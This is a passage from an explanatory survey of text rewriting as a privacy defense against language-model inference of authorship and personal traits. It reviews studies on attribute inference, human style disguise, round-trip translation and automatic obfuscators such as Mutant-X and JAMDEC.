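# Text rewriting as a defense against machine inference of authorship and personal attributes

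## What a text reveals about its writer and what a rewriting defense must achieve

Rewriting a text before releasing it can help writers hide their identity or traits such as age, home town or job. They may rewrite it by hand, ask a chatbot to do it, or use an anonymizer, a system that rewrites text to remove or blur clues to these things. An older approach, style obfuscation, changes a text's style but keeps its meaning, so that its author is harder to identify. It developed in response to stylometry, which identifies authors by measuring writing habits such as function words, punctuation and sentence length. Since 2023 much of the attention has gone to large language models, which can guess a stranger's traits from ordinary posts without being trained to do so.

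### Three kinds of clue

Here is an invented comment from a forum thread about tiredness. The writer gives no name, age or address.

> I'm a nurse and on nights all month. Ferry was off again so I got in just as my youngest left to sit her Highers... pure done in, so I am!!

| Words in the comment | Kind of clue | What a reader can take from them |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm a nurse" | stated fact | occupation |
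| "Ferry was off again" | content that implies a fact | home and work lie on opposite sides of the water |
| "my youngest left to sit her Highers" | content that implies a fact | lives in Scotland, has children, is probably forty or older |
| "pure done in, so I am" | style | speech of the Glasgow area |
| the three dots, the doubled exclamation mark, the missing "the" before "ferry" | style | habits that may recur in the writer's other posts |

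Stated facts are easy for both attackers and defenders to find. Inferring a fact that the text only implies takes outside knowledge. If a writer mentions their child's Highers, a reader who has never heard of these exams learns only that the writer has a child at school, while one who knows that Scottish pupils mostly sit them at 16 or 17 can infer the country and make a fair guess at the writer's age. Language models have a great deal of such knowledge. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn". GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time, placed the commuter in Melbourne, where drivers make that maneuver.

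Some features of style, such as dialect, suggest where a writer is from or which generation they belong to. Others, such as punctuation habits, don't suggest either but help match texts by the same writer.

Style can also mislead. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, showed six language models three handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match each answer to its writer: a boy of 17, a woman of 28 or a man of 45. The boy's answer was the most formal and hedged. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 got 94% of the matches right. DeepSeek V4 got 23%, below the 33% expected from random matching, and assigned the boy's answer to an adult in 90% of trials. When Lee withheld the ages and asked the models to estimate them, even the best model came within about three years of the boy's age only a third of the time. Three texts that run against the stereotype can't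 be used to estimate how often models misjudge age in general. But the results show that models can mistake formality for adulthood, so an atypical style may give a writer some protection even without rewriting.

### Who the attacker is and what the attacker wants

In this literature, the attacker is anyone who runs a model on a text to infer who wrote it or what traits the writer has. The term doesn't imply malice, and the attacker may have any of three aims.

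Attribute inference means working out a personal trait, such as age, sex, place or occupation, from a text that does not state it. Applied to the comment above, it points to a middle-aged parent in Scotland. Authorship attribution means naming the person or account that wrote a text. A ward manager who knows that one of thirty nurses wrote the comment has a closed set of candidates. If the writer may work at another hospital, the set is open, and "none of these" must be a possible answer. *A Systematic Exploration of Text Decomposition and Budget Distribution* (Meisenbacher, Kleinert and Matthes, 2026) uses reviews by ten prolific Yelp authors, far fewer candidates than on the open internet.

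Linkage means establishing that two texts or accounts belong to the same person, whether or not anyone learns the person's name. *AIDBench* (Wen, Guo and Zhang, 2024) describes linkage as a risk in academic peer review. A conference gives each reviewer a random identifier, but a reader who can match reviews by the same person can tie several identifiers to one reviewer.

An attacker who succeeds at one aim is closer to the others, because inferred traits can help identify the writer. Staab and colleagues cite a 2002 estimate that a few traits, such as location, gender and date of birth, uniquely identify half of the US population. Everyday details can have the same effect, since there may be only one night nurse who commutes by a particular ferry and has a daughter in her exam year.

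How much a text reveals depends partly on who is reading it. An ordinary reader sees one comment, or whatever else the account has posted. A platform holds the whole history, often with account data that rewriting can't change. Chat histories can reach more people than their writers may expect. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, mention researchers, public datasets, court orders and advertising. Employers read staff feedback and job applications. *Beyond the Name* (2026) tested open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on de-identified résumés. The models recovered the applicant's demographic group at an overall rate of 0.757, although with the faintest cues the rate ranged from 0.086 to 0.690, depending on the model.

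A writer who pastes the original comment into a hosted chatbot also discloses it to the company that runs the model, and rewriting the comment cannot undo that disclosure. *Language Models Are Advanced Anonymizers* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2024) raises this problem and points to models that run on the writer's own machine.

Attackers also differ in what they know about the defense. A static attacker treats the rewritten text as ordinary text. An adaptive attacker knows that a rewriting defense is in use and trains or prompts its model accordingly. *Just Rewrite It Again* (2024) describes how each kind of attacker trains a classifier. The static attacker trains on public texts whose writers' traits are known, then applies the classifier to the rewritten texts. The adaptive attacker first runs the same rewriter over those public texts and trains on the output. Suppose a rewriter turns every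 "so I am" into "indeed". The static attacker takes "indeed" as a sign that the writer is slightly pompous. The adaptive attacker has trained on thousands of texts with the same substitution, so it can link "indeed" to writers from Glasgow. An attacker who uses a language model may not need to train anything, because a sentence in the prompt can describe the defense.

### How much language models infer

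Many later experiments borrow the prompts, scoring rules or list of traits from *Beyond Memorization*. Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich collected 520 public Reddit profiles with 5,814 comments from 2012 to early 2016. They read the profiles themselves and recorded what they could infer about each writer's age, sex, location, place of birth, occupation, education, relationship status and income. They also rated how hard each trait was to find on a scale from 1 to 5. At level 1, the writer states the trait almost directly, as when a doctoral student mentions having finished a master's degree. A typical level 3 case is a rant in Singaporean English that never names Singapore. In a level 5 case, the reader has to infer Athens from a memory of a baptism and of a pram ride around ancient ruins, half of which are now in the British Museum.

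They then gave the comments to nine language models. GPT-4 did best. Its first guess was right for 85.5% of the traits, and one of its first three guesses was right for 95.2%. It was most accurate on sex (97.8%) and place of birth (92.7%), followed by location (86.2%) and age (78.3%), and least accurate on income (62.5%). An exact age counted as right if it fell within five years of the truth. Larger models did better than smaller ones. Meta's Llama 2 scored 51% with 7 billion parameters and 66% with 70 billion.

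Unlike the models, the human labelers could see which Reddit forum each comment came from and could use a search engine for the hard cases. Even so, the labeling took two people 112 hours in all, which the team priced at about $2,250. GPT-4 went through the same profiles in 27.5 minutes for about $20. The price is probably the more important result, because hardly anyone would have paid to profile every user of a forum, even though a determined investigator could always have profiled one.

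The 85.5% measures how well GPT-4 agrees with careful human readers about traits those readers could find, not the chance that a model will correctly infer a given fact about a given person. The team drew comments from forums likely to reveal personal traits and scored only the traits that a human reader had found with reasonable certainty. That left 1,066 labels, about a quarter of the 4,160 possible for eight traits and 520 people. No one asked the Reddit users whether the labels were true.

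Zaman and Garimella avoid the last problem because their participants reported their own traits. In February 2026, 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan donated their complete ChatGPT histories. The researchers removed every message that a filter flagged as stating the person's age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity, then had Llama 3.3, an open-weight model, guess traits from the rest. They measured its performance with weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both how many of the model's guesses are right and how many members of each group it finds. The model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age in four brackets. Always guessing the most common answer would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23.

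The model correctly identified only half of the women, and when it mistook a woman for a man, it was usually because she wrote about technical topics. It placed nobody over 45 in the right age bracket, and it missed about half of the Pakistani users, often taking them for Americans or Britons. Such inference exposes people who fit the stereotype, but it may also harm those who don't if an advertiser or a lender acts on the wrong description.

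A second measurement from 2026 is higher. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested several ways of profiling people with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. When given a person's posts and asked for a profile, the model correctly inferred 88.7% of the traits on a set of synthetic Reddit-style users with eight labeled traits. On real Reddit users, with only age and sex to guess and direct self-disclosures filtered out, it was correct for 92.1%. The paper also introduces a profiler that cites the posts behind each guess, and the typical citation covered about 3% of a real user's posts. Those posts alone allowed a correct inference in 51.9% of cases, compared with 7.5% for an equal number of random posts. A writer might therefore gain a lot by editing a handful of posts, but would need to know which ones. Neither team used the strongest models available in 2026, so these numbers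 are better read as lower bounds.

The traditional defense is to delete names, addresses and other direct identifiers. This does not stop attribute inference, because the model uses the remaining details, such as a mention of an exam or a ferry, and the writer's phrasing. It connects these with what it learned in training about who writes such things.

Staab and colleagues measured this with a commercial tool from Microsoft's Azure service, which they set to mask every location, organization, date, age, number and person it could detect, including words like "husband". GPT-4's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to about 55%. Masking helped most with traits that people had more or less stated, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. On the hardest traits, it fell only from 69.2% to 61.5%. On the nurse's comment, such a tool would probably mask "nurse" and "month" but leave Scotland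 easy to infer.

### How researchers score protection

A perfect defense would leave an attacker who knows about the defense no better off than one who never saw the text. Most experiments approximate this by comparing the attacker's accuracy before and after rewriting. In the 2024 paper, Staab and colleagues ran the Azure tool on a slightly smaller set of the Reddit profiles, and GPT-4's accuracy across all traits fell from 86.7% to 66.3%.

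Older evaluations counted how many of the sensitive words a tool had caught. The same paper shows the flaw in this measure with the example of someone who writes that they were 9 when the first iPhone came out and that they are 25 now. A tool that deletes one of the two statements scores 50%, yet anyone can still work out the writer's age from the other. Researchers have been slow to move away from this measure. *How do we measure privacy in text?* (Ren, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 47 papers that measure privacy in anonymized text and found 18 that check for leftover identifiers and 9 that test whether an attacker can still infer traits.

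An accuracy figure also needs a baseline, the score an attacker would get without reading anything. Zaman and Garimella's sample has 697 men and 360 women, so an attacker who always answers "male" is right in 697 of 1,057 cases, or 66%. The model correctly identified 89% of the men and 50% of the women, which comes to about 800 right answers, or 76%. Reading months of each person's conversations therefore raised accuracy by about 10 percentage points, which is 29% of the 34 points that separate the baseline from perfect accuracy. On this measure, a rewriter would need to bring accuracy down to 66%, rather than to zero, to be fully effective.

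For authorship, the baseline is usually much lower. With fifty equally likely candidates, it is 2%, so an attacker who is right 20% of the time does ten times better than chance. A shortlist may also be enough for an attacker, so Wen and colleagues report how often a model ranks a text by the right author in its top five, as well as how often it ranks one first.

An attacker who does worse than blind guessing is still learning something from the text, and only has to find out how to interpret it. Low accuracy can therefore make a text look better protected than it is. *Residual Attribute Leakage Is an Interface* (Duong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) scores each text by the same kind of fraction as above, (p − π) / (1 − π), where p is the probability that the model gives to the true answer after reading the text, π is the probability it gives without the text, and negative values count as zero.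 The paper tests this score with a deliberately bad editor, which swapped the words that reveal the patient's sex in medical case descriptions, such as "he" for "she" and "wife" for "husband". The model gave the true sex an average probability of only 0.252, so the swap scored as more private than blanking the same words out. When told about the swap, the model gave the true sex an average probability of 0.769 on the same texts, which shows that they still contained the information.

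A correct guess after rewriting is also ambiguous. Most models will presumably guess that the nurse is a woman because most nurses are women, and changing the punctuation won't alter that. In the 2024 paper, Staab and colleagues had the attacking model mark whether each guess rested on evidence in the text or on such a general tendency, but they left open whether a trait counts as protected when only the tendency remains. It may not matter to the writer why the guess is right. An average accuracy of 66% over a thousand people also doesn't show whose town is still obvious, and Ren and colleagues warn that a drop in an attacker's accuracy does not guarantee that the trait is safe.

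### What the rewriting costs

Deleting the whole comment would protect the nurse completely, so the other half of the score is utility, which measures how much of the original meaning, tone and readability the rewriting preserves. Here is one possible rewrite.

> I'm working night shifts this month. My trip home was delayed and I arrived just as my child was leaving for an exam. I'm exhausted.

This works in a thread about tiredness, though it is duller, but it would be useless in one about unreliable ferries. No single number can express both judgments, but researchers need numbers and have three main ways of getting them.

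Overlap measures such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words and phrases that the original and the rewrite share. They are easy to compute but fit this task badly. Changing "Ferry was off again" to "Ferry was on again" keeps nearly every word and reverses the meaning, while a faithful paraphrase in a new style scores poorly even though that is what a style defense should produce. Ren and colleagues found that some researchers treat a high BLEU score as a sign of leakage, so the same score can count for a rewrite in one paper and against it in another. Embedding measures such as BERTScore and SBERT convert each text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and compare those, so they penalize paraphrase less. A third method is to have a language model rate readability and preserved meaning from 1 to 10. A common utility score, which *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization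 Evaluation* (2026) adopts from the Zurich group, rescales these two ratings and averages them with a ROUGE score, so a fluent rewrite that loses the original's main point can still score fairly well.

In *Tau-Eval*, Loiseau, Sileo and colleagues (2025) tested whether measures such as BERTScore predict how useful an anonymized text will be. They ran a range of anonymizers, ran classifiers on the output for ordinary tasks, and compared each measure's ranking of the anonymizers with the ranking by classifier performance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation, BERTScore reached 0.867 on a medical reasoning task and 0.007 on a hate speech detection task.

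The hate-speech task also shows that a rewriter can damage a text in ways its user didn't ask for. When Loiseau and colleagues had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash redact personal information, a classifier's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell only from 95.2% to 94.8%, but the score for detecting hate speech fell from 83.0 to 41.6. They suspect the cause is the model's safety training, which discourages it from repeating abuse. An anonymizer may likewise remove the anger from a writer's complaint about an employer, along with the employer's name.

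## People rewriting their own text

People who rewrite their own text can choose to keep its tone, such as the anger in a complaint, and they don't have to show the original to a chatbot company. They also need no special software, which matters to an employee who wants to report wrongdoing but has only a monitored work computer. However, they may lack the skill to disguise their text well. Researchers have mostly tested whether people can disguise their style, by asking them to write something in disguise and checking whether a classifier can still pick the author from a closed set of candidates.

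### Disguising one's style

The best-known experiment, reported in *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012), recruited writers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for small online tasks. Of 100 submissions, 45 met the requirements. Each writer supplied at least 6,500 words of earlier formal writing, such as school essays and work reports, and wrote two new passages of about 500 words each. In one passage, they described their neighborhood as if for a college application and tried to hide their identity by changing how they wrote, with no instructions on how to do so. For the other, they read 2,500 words of Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road*, then narrated their own day in the third person in McCarthy's spare, grim style. The task took about an hour and paid three dollars, plus a two-dollar bonus for following the guidelines.

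The researchers also tried round-trip translation, a defense that requires no effort from the writer, in which software translates a text into another language and back. They ran it on ordinary passages by 12 volunteers from an earlier study.

Three classifiers were trained on each person's earlier writing and then used to identify the author of each new passage. The simplest was a small neural network that used nine measurements, including average sentence length and two readability scores. Another used word choice and gave more weight to words with many synonyms, because choosing a word like "verdant" over its alternatives is a strong clue to who wrote the passage. The most accurate was a support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that learns boundaries between authors. It used 557 features, of which 403 were function-word frequencies.

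The SVM was right more than 80% of the time on ordinary writing by 40 candidates. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* (2022) reports that the SVM's accuracy fell below 10% when the writers disguised their style and below 5% when they imitated McCarthy. A random guess would be right 2.5% of the time. The other two classifiers did no better than chance on the disguised passages. Imitation can also throw suspicion on someone else. When the researchers added McCarthy to the candidates, the classifiers attributed up to 67% of the imitations to him, although the SVM made this mistake only about half as often as the others.

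The SVM stayed somewhat above chance on disguised text in Brennan and colleagues' results, although they concluded that disguise reduces stylometry to random guessing. Other classifiers did better. In 2010, Juola and Vescovi tested 160 combinations of text preparation, features and algorithms on the 12 volunteers' passages. *Defending Against Authorship Identification Attacks* (Wang, 2023) reports that most of these combinations beat chance by a clear margin on the disguised passages. The most informative features were sequences of three characters, which the first tests on those passages had left out. A disguise that defeats one classifier may therefore do little against another that measures different writing habits.

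Software may also be able to detect that a writer has disguised their style. *A Survey of Relevant Text Mining Technology* describes a small test in which software correctly flagged five of six deceptive documents and cleared 22 of 28 honest ones. A suspicious employer could learn from such a result that the writer had tried to hide their identity, but not who the writer was.

### The same experiment with a control group

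Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026), in *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, reran the 2012 analysis on the original texts and repeated the experiment with new writers. They collected the new texts in the spring of 2019, about seven years before publication.

For the rerun, they rebuilt the SVM as closely as they could and got 82.1% accuracy on ordinary writing by 40 candidates, almost exactly the original figure. Both strategies again reduced accuracy sharply, though by less than before, and imitation again worked better than disguise against the SVM. Wang's 2023 survey, which draws on an early version of this work, puts the SVM's accuracy on disguised passages at about 35% with five candidates and 15% with 40, the latter being six times chance. The survey attributes the SVM's stronger performance to better scaling of the features before training. A much simpler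 classifier using only 512 function words also beat chance.

The new experiment dealt with a more serious problem with the 2012 study, which compared the classifiers' accuracy on disguised neighborhood essays with their accuracy on ordinary school and work writing. People tend to submit several pieces on similar subjects, so a classifier trained on three of a student's marketing essays can easily attribute a fourth to that student. The subject doesn't help in this way with an essay about a neighborhood, even if the writer disguises nothing. Part of the fall in accuracy may therefore have come from the change of subject.

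Wang, Juola and Riddell added a control group to separate the two effects. They randomly assigned 65 people to write the neighborhood essay normally (21), in disguise (27) or in the style of McCarthy (17). They also ran the control group's essays through Google Translate. The table shows how often the SVM identified the right author.

| Defense | 5 candidates | 10 candidates | 15 candidates | 20 candidates |
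|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group) | 48.9% | 36.6% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Disguising one's style | 29.4% | 14.0% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Imitating McCarthy | 34.5% | 21.5% | 19.4% | too few writers |
| Translation via Japanese | 34.8% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 19.6% |
| Translation via German | 38.9% | 26.5% | 23.6% | 22.6% |
| Translation via German, then Japanese | 39.7% | 28.9% | 25.1% | 23.6% |
| Random guess | 20.0% | 10.0% | 6.7% | 5.0% |

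The main claim from 2012 held up, since both manual strategies made authors harder to identify, but the effect was smaller. With ten candidates, disguise lowered accuracy from 37% to 14%, a much smaller drop than the 2012 fall from above 80%. Disguise still removed 22.6 of the 26.6 percentage points between the control group and chance, or about 85% of the classifier's advantage. Imitation removed 57% of that advantage, and translation via Japanese removed 49%.

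The two manual strategies also changed order, with disguise now ahead of imitation. Wang, Juola and Riddell suggest that some participants may have been better at the task than others, or that the topic made a difference. The writers of 2012 imitated McCarthy while narrating a day in the third person, which is close to what happens in *The Road*, and imitating him is probably harder in a college application about one's street.

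The groups are small: an accuracy of 4.3% on 27 disguised essays amounts to about one correct answer, and 30.2% on 21 ordinary essays to about six. The paper reports very small p-values for every comparison, but it gets its 1,000 sets of candidates per test by drawing repeatedly from the same few writers, so the p-values probably make the results look more certain than they are. Deliberate disguise fairly clearly helped against this classifier, but it is much less clear whether it reduced the risk to chance.

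An attacker who has more of a person's writing can also identify that person more accurately. In 2014, Almishari and colleagues paid crowd workers to rewrite other people's Yelp reviews. They had an average of 14,751 words by each reviewer for training, about twice as many as in the 2012 experiment. According to Wang, rewriting reduced a classifier's accuracy with 40 candidates from 95% to 55%, still far above the 2.5% expected by chance. With 1,000 candidates, the classifier was still right 10% of the time, a hundred times the rate expected by chance. Wang thinks the larger amount of training text is the main reason rewriting gave less protection than in 2012. If so, someone who has posted under their own name for years should expect less protection from disguising their writing than the 2012 participants got.

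The task was also easy in one respect, because participants had to disguise their style for only one short essay. Wang points out that style is a habit that a writer may not be able to suppress for long. On the other hand, the participants were amateurs earning a few dollars, with nothing to lose if a classifier identified them, whereas a whistleblower might well spend more than an hour on the disguise.

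### Translating there and back

In 2012 Brennan and colleagues judged round-trip translation a failure. The SVM and the neural network, both using the nine simple measurements, identified about 65% of the authors before translation and between 44% and 59% after Google's software translated the text into German or Japanese and back. The synonym classifier's accuracy changed little, from 84.5% before translation to 80.5% after German and 84.8% after Japanese, but it fell to 75% when the text went through both languages.

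Translation also garbled many of the texts. The longer route turned a line from *The Road* about how the things you put into your head stay there forever into "You are dead, that there always is set". A simpler sentence, about passing through a city at noon, stayed readable through all three routes, but it changed so little that the translations hid almost nothing.

Google had switched to neural translation by the time of the 2019 experiment, and the results were better. Translating the essays into Japanese and back protected the writers about as well as imitating McCarthy did. It worked better than using German, perhaps because fewer sentences came back unchanged. Adding a second language did not help further. The evidence for translation is better controlled than the evidence for disguise, because the SVM was tested on the same essays before and after translation, while the disguised and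 ordinary essays came from different people.

Most sentences kept their meaning in translation, but some did not. One participant's "caffeine fueled cramming" in cafés turned into cafés "in which many hours of caffeine were founded". Spelling mistakes caused particular trouble. Some turned into nonsense, as when a misspelled "football" became "foot bales", and others went through unchanged. If "optomistic" comes back unchanged, the text keeps a habit that may appear throughout the writer's other posts. It therefore makes sense to correct the spelling before translating and to check the result afterwards.

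Wang's survey tests round-trip translation on a realistic case. Machine Zone, a games company, sued an anonymous reviewer on Glassdoor, a site where employees rate their employers, and tried to make the site identify the reviewer. An appeals court sided with Glassdoor. To explore whether stylometry might have helped the company, Wang used 17 writers as stand-ins for its staff. A function-word classifier ranked the true author of a sample text first, with a probability of 0.18, compared with 0.06 for a random guess. After the text was translated into German and back, the classifier ranked the author third. That would protect the reviewer if the company acted only on the top name, but it would offer less protection if the company questioned the first three people on the list.

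For this test Wang used a translator that runs on the writer's own computer. The replication used Google's online service but warns that a whistleblower should never do so, because a government or large company that monitors internet traffic may see the text.

### Hiding a trait

Disguising one's style doesn't remove clues in the content, such as a mention of a ferry or an exam. To hide a trait, writers have to recognize which words reveal it and then change them. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) tested both steps with 240 adults in the United States. ("PII" stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers.) Each participant saw four short comments from SynthPAI, a collection of artificial forum posts by invented people. Each comment allowed a language model to infer one of eight traits. Participants first rated how likely it was that a model could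 infer each of the eight. The researchers then told them which trait a model could infer and asked them to rewrite the comment to prevent this.

On average, participants recognized 48% of the inferable traits. Random guessing would have scored 40%, since two of the five possible answers counted as a yes. Participants did best on location (67%) and worst on occupation (21%). 8% recognized all four traits, and 14% recognized none. Frequent chatbot users did no better than people who rarely used chatbots.

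Participants could also raise their hit rate by suspecting every trait, so the researchers calculated a second score that gives equal weight to spotting the inferable trait and to ruling out the other seven. The average was 0.58. The researchers compare this with 0.40 for random clicking, but someone who answered "very unlikely" to every question would have scored 0.50. By that standard, people could barely tell a revealing comment from a harmless one. Participants also knew the study was about privacy, and they would presumably be less alert in everyday conversation.

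Although the participants knew which trait to hide, only 28% of their rewrites stopped the model from inferring it. ChatGPT, given the same information and one plain instruction, succeeded in 50% of its rewrites.

Wang, Taft and colleagues also tested Rescriber, a browser extension that looks for personal details in a message before the user sends it to a chatbot. The user can replace a detail with a placeholder, so that "Alex" becomes "[NAME1]", or with vaguer wording, so that a street address becomes "near Central Park" (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2024, *Rescriber*). The extension can run on a small language model on the user's own computer. In the comparison, placeholders blocked 24% of inferences and vaguer wording blocked 12%. These rates leave out the 22% of comments in which Rescriber found nothing to change. Counting those comments as failures would lower the rates to about 19% and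 9%.

Rescriber's developers acknowledge that they did not design it to prevent inference. Their study with 12 ChatGPT users showed that it helped people disclose less. Participants liked the version that used a small model about as much as the one that used GPT-4o, even though GPT-4o caught more unnecessary details, so how safe a tool feels may be a poor guide to how well it protects users.

Wang, Taft and colleagues then looked at how people had edited the comments. They classified 124 rewrites, some of which combined several strategies.

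| Strategy | Rewrites that used it | Share that blocked the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing | 60% | 37% |
| Deleting words | 33% | 63% |
| Making details more general | 19% | 67% |
| Adding ambiguity | 11% | 71% |
| Adding false or irrelevant information | 10% | 58% |

The researchers chose roughly equal numbers of successful and failed rewrites, so the success rates here are higher than in the whole study and are useful only for comparing strategies. The 71% for ambiguity comes from just 14 rewrites, too few to rank it above deletion. The weakness of paraphrasing is clearer, because 47 of the 74 rewrites that used it failed.

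Paraphrasing usually failed because it changed the wording around a clue but kept the clue. In one comment, a taxi driver described getting more respect from people for "driving them around". A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model still inferred the job. ChatGPT wrote "interacting with them" instead, which removed the reference to driving. Paraphrases that worked tended to replace the revealing word itself, as when "shakshuka" became a "tomato and egg dish" and no longer pointed to a birthplace in Jerusalem.

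Deletion could fail in the same way. One participant shortened a comment about the writer's business degree but left in "MBA", so the model still inferred the degree. Another wrote "my degree" and succeeded with a single change.

People sometimes removed clues that ChatGPT left in. In a comment about a ghost in Munich's Residenz, ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. Few palaces fit that description, and the model still inferred Munich. A participant replaced the palace with a "local ghost story spot" and the monarch with a man, and dropped "ornate". This worked because it obscured all three clues.

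Some of the successful rewrites lost much of the original meaning. One comment complained that every hidden spot downtown turns out to be on Instagram already. A participant reduced it to "People on social media know a lot of places," which hid the writer's age but also removed most of the complaint. The study measured preserved meaning with BERTScore, which was usually above 0.9 even for successful rewrites, so a high score is weak evidence that a rewrite kept the meaning. The participants' versions still scored lower than either tool's, which suggests that people on average changed the text more than ChatGPT did, although they protected the writers less.

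The comments belonged to fictional people, and 28% of participants felt no concern about any of the four traits they saw. People may try harder to hide their own secrets, and knowing which facts about themselves are true should help them look for clues. In the style experiments, participants wrote a new text in a disguised style instead of editing one they had already written. None of these studies had people rewrite their own posts and then tested whether a model could still infer something true about them. The 28% is a rough indication of how difficult the task is for untrained people, even when someone tells them what to hide.

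### Why writers miss the clues

Much of a person's style is in words they hardly notice. English has fewer than 400 function words, but they make up more than half of daily speech. Chung and Pennebaker (2007) argue in *The Psychological Functions of Function Words* that people have almost no control over these words in conversation and little memory of them afterwards. They ask readers to guess how often "a", "an" and "the" appeared on the last page, which few would have counted. These articles make up 6.6% of the words in the chapter, compared with 4.0% in ordinary speech.

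The participants in the 2012 study changed noticeable features of their writing. Many said they had "dumbed down" their writing, and their texts do contain shorter sentences and simpler words. The nine-feature neural network measured roughly these features, which may be why its accuracy fell to chance. The SVM also counted function words and common letter sequences, and it kept some of its accuracy. Even writers who know what to change may find it hard to do. Wang reports that users of Anonymouth, a program that advises writers on hiding their style, had trouble following its suggestions when these covered a large set of features, so the developers cut the set to nine.

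People also misjudge which words are revealing. *Real Men Don't Say "Cute"* describes an experiment in which people guessed the gender, age, education and politics of social media users from their language. They were often right, but they relied too heavily on some stereotypes. A man who believes that only women write "cute" might delete it and leave in words that indicate his sex more reliably.

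Writers can easily miss clues in the content of their own text because those clues look ordinary to them. A writer who has always lived in the same place may not know that a word is rare elsewhere. The Scottish nurse may not think to change "Highers" because, to them, these are simply the exams that everyone sits.

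## Automatic style obfuscators tested on authorship classifiers

Software can count the function words that writers overlook, so researchers have tried to automate disguise entirely. Early programs followed fixed rules. *A Girl Has No Name* (Mahmood, Ahmad and colleagues, 2019) describes one from 2016 that measured features such as sentence length and the share of punctuation, then moved each toward the average of a large collection of texts. It split or merged sentences, swapped synonyms and added common spelling mistakes. Such rules work on any text, but they often break the grammar.

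More capable programs appeared between 2017 and 2024. Few writers would choose them in 2026, now that any chatbot can rewrite a text on request. But their developers tested them on texts by known authors and against named classifiers, so readers can see unusually clearly what each program changes and leaves alone.

### Four ways to rewrite

Mahmood and colleagues built Mutant-X, a genetic algorithm that randomly replaces words in a text, keeps the versions that best confuse a classifier, and then varies those again.

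1. Mutant-X copies the text and replaces 5% of its words, which is about 25 words in a text of 500. It picks the words at random but skips names. Each replacement comes from the word's nearest neighbors in a word embedding, a map that places words with similar uses close together. Ordinary embeddings put "bad" next to "good", so the team reordered the neighbors by sentiment, which brings up "solid" instead.
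2. It makes five such variants of every text in the pool, and creates more by joining the first half of one variant to the second half of another.
3. It scores all the variants, keeps the best five and starts again, for up to 25 rounds.
4. It stops as soon as the classifier attributes a variant to someone else.

The program repeats this search 100 times for each text and returns the successful variant that is closest to the original. The score in step 3, which the paper calls fitness, is

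F = 1 / (0.75 × C + 0.25 × (1 − M))

Here C is the probability that the classifier gives to the true author. M is the variant's METEOR score, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many words the variant shares with the original, counting synonyms and different forms of the same word as matches. For example, a variant with a C of 0.8 and an M of 0.9 has a fitness of 1 / (0.6 + 0.025), or 1.6. A variant with a C of 0.4 and an M of 0.6 has a fitness of 1 / (0.3 + 0.1), or 2.5, so Mutant-X ranks it higher.

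Mutant-X needs no earlier writing by the author, but it must repeatedly query a classifier that can already recognize that author. A whistleblower has no such access to an employer's software and would have to guess which classifier the employer uses.

*A4NT* (Shetty, Schiele and Fritz, 2017) treats disguise as a kind of translation. It uses a network to rewrite sentences by one group of writers, such as teenagers, so that they look like another group's, such as adults'. Translation software usually learns from pairs of sentences with the same meaning, but nobody has a large collection of teenage blog posts rewritten by adults. The team therefore trained two networks against each other. One rewrites teenagers' sentences, and the other, a classifier, learns to distinguish the results from sentences that adults wrote. As the classifier improves, the rewriter has to improve too.

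A rewriter with no other goal could produce any adult-sounding sentence, whatever the input. Training therefore minimizes a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = w₁ × (−log p(adult | rewrite)) + w₂ × (−log p(original | rewrite)) + w₃ × (−log p(rewrite))

The classifier gives the probability in the first term. The probability in the middle term comes from a second rewriter that works in the opposite direction, from adult to teenager. If this second rewriter can easily recover the original sentence, the first rewrite has probably kept the meaning. The last probability comes from a language model and is low when the word order is garbled.

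*JAMDEC* (Fisher, Lu and colleagues, 2024) writes new sentences instead of editing the originals. It uses GPT-2 XL, an old model small enough to run on the writer's own machine. JAMDEC first picks out keywords, partly by choosing words that are hard for a language model to predict, since these tend to carry the content. GPT-2 XL then continues from the preceding sentences and generates many candidates that contain the keywords. The search favors candidates that differ from one another, so that they cover a range of styles. Two filters then remove candidates that don't match the original's meaning or are ungrammatical. If no candidate passes, JAMDEC returns the original sentence.

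The grammar filter may also favor standard English. Fisher and colleagues warn that it could "correct" African American English. Some writers would see that change as an insult, and others as part of the disguise.

*StyleRemix* (2024) gives the user more control over what changes. It uses LoRA modules, small sets of weights added to a language model to adjust its behavior without retraining the whole model. Each module changes a text along one named style axis, such as length or formality. Training the modules requires the same content in different styles, so the project built 16 such collections and had people check them. A writer whose long, formal sentences stand out could ask for shorter, more casual ones and leave everything else alone. The user can also see which aspects of style the program changed, which is hard to tell from a chatbot's rewrite.

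### One passage, two programs

Fisher and colleagues ran the same short passage from an essay about identity theft through several programs. In it, the essay's writer warns that a former partner with a grudge can do a lot of damage quickly. The table compares the passage's first full sentence with the versions from Mutant-X and JAMDEC.

| | Original | Mutant-X | JAMDEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening | "An ex holding a grudge can do a lot of damage" | "An ex holding a bitterness able ought a lot of damage" | "When the ex is holding his grudge against the person" |
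| Length | 17 words | 17 words | 52 words |
| "a" and "an" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| "he", "his" and "him" | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Commas | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Subject | a vengeful former partner | the same | the same |

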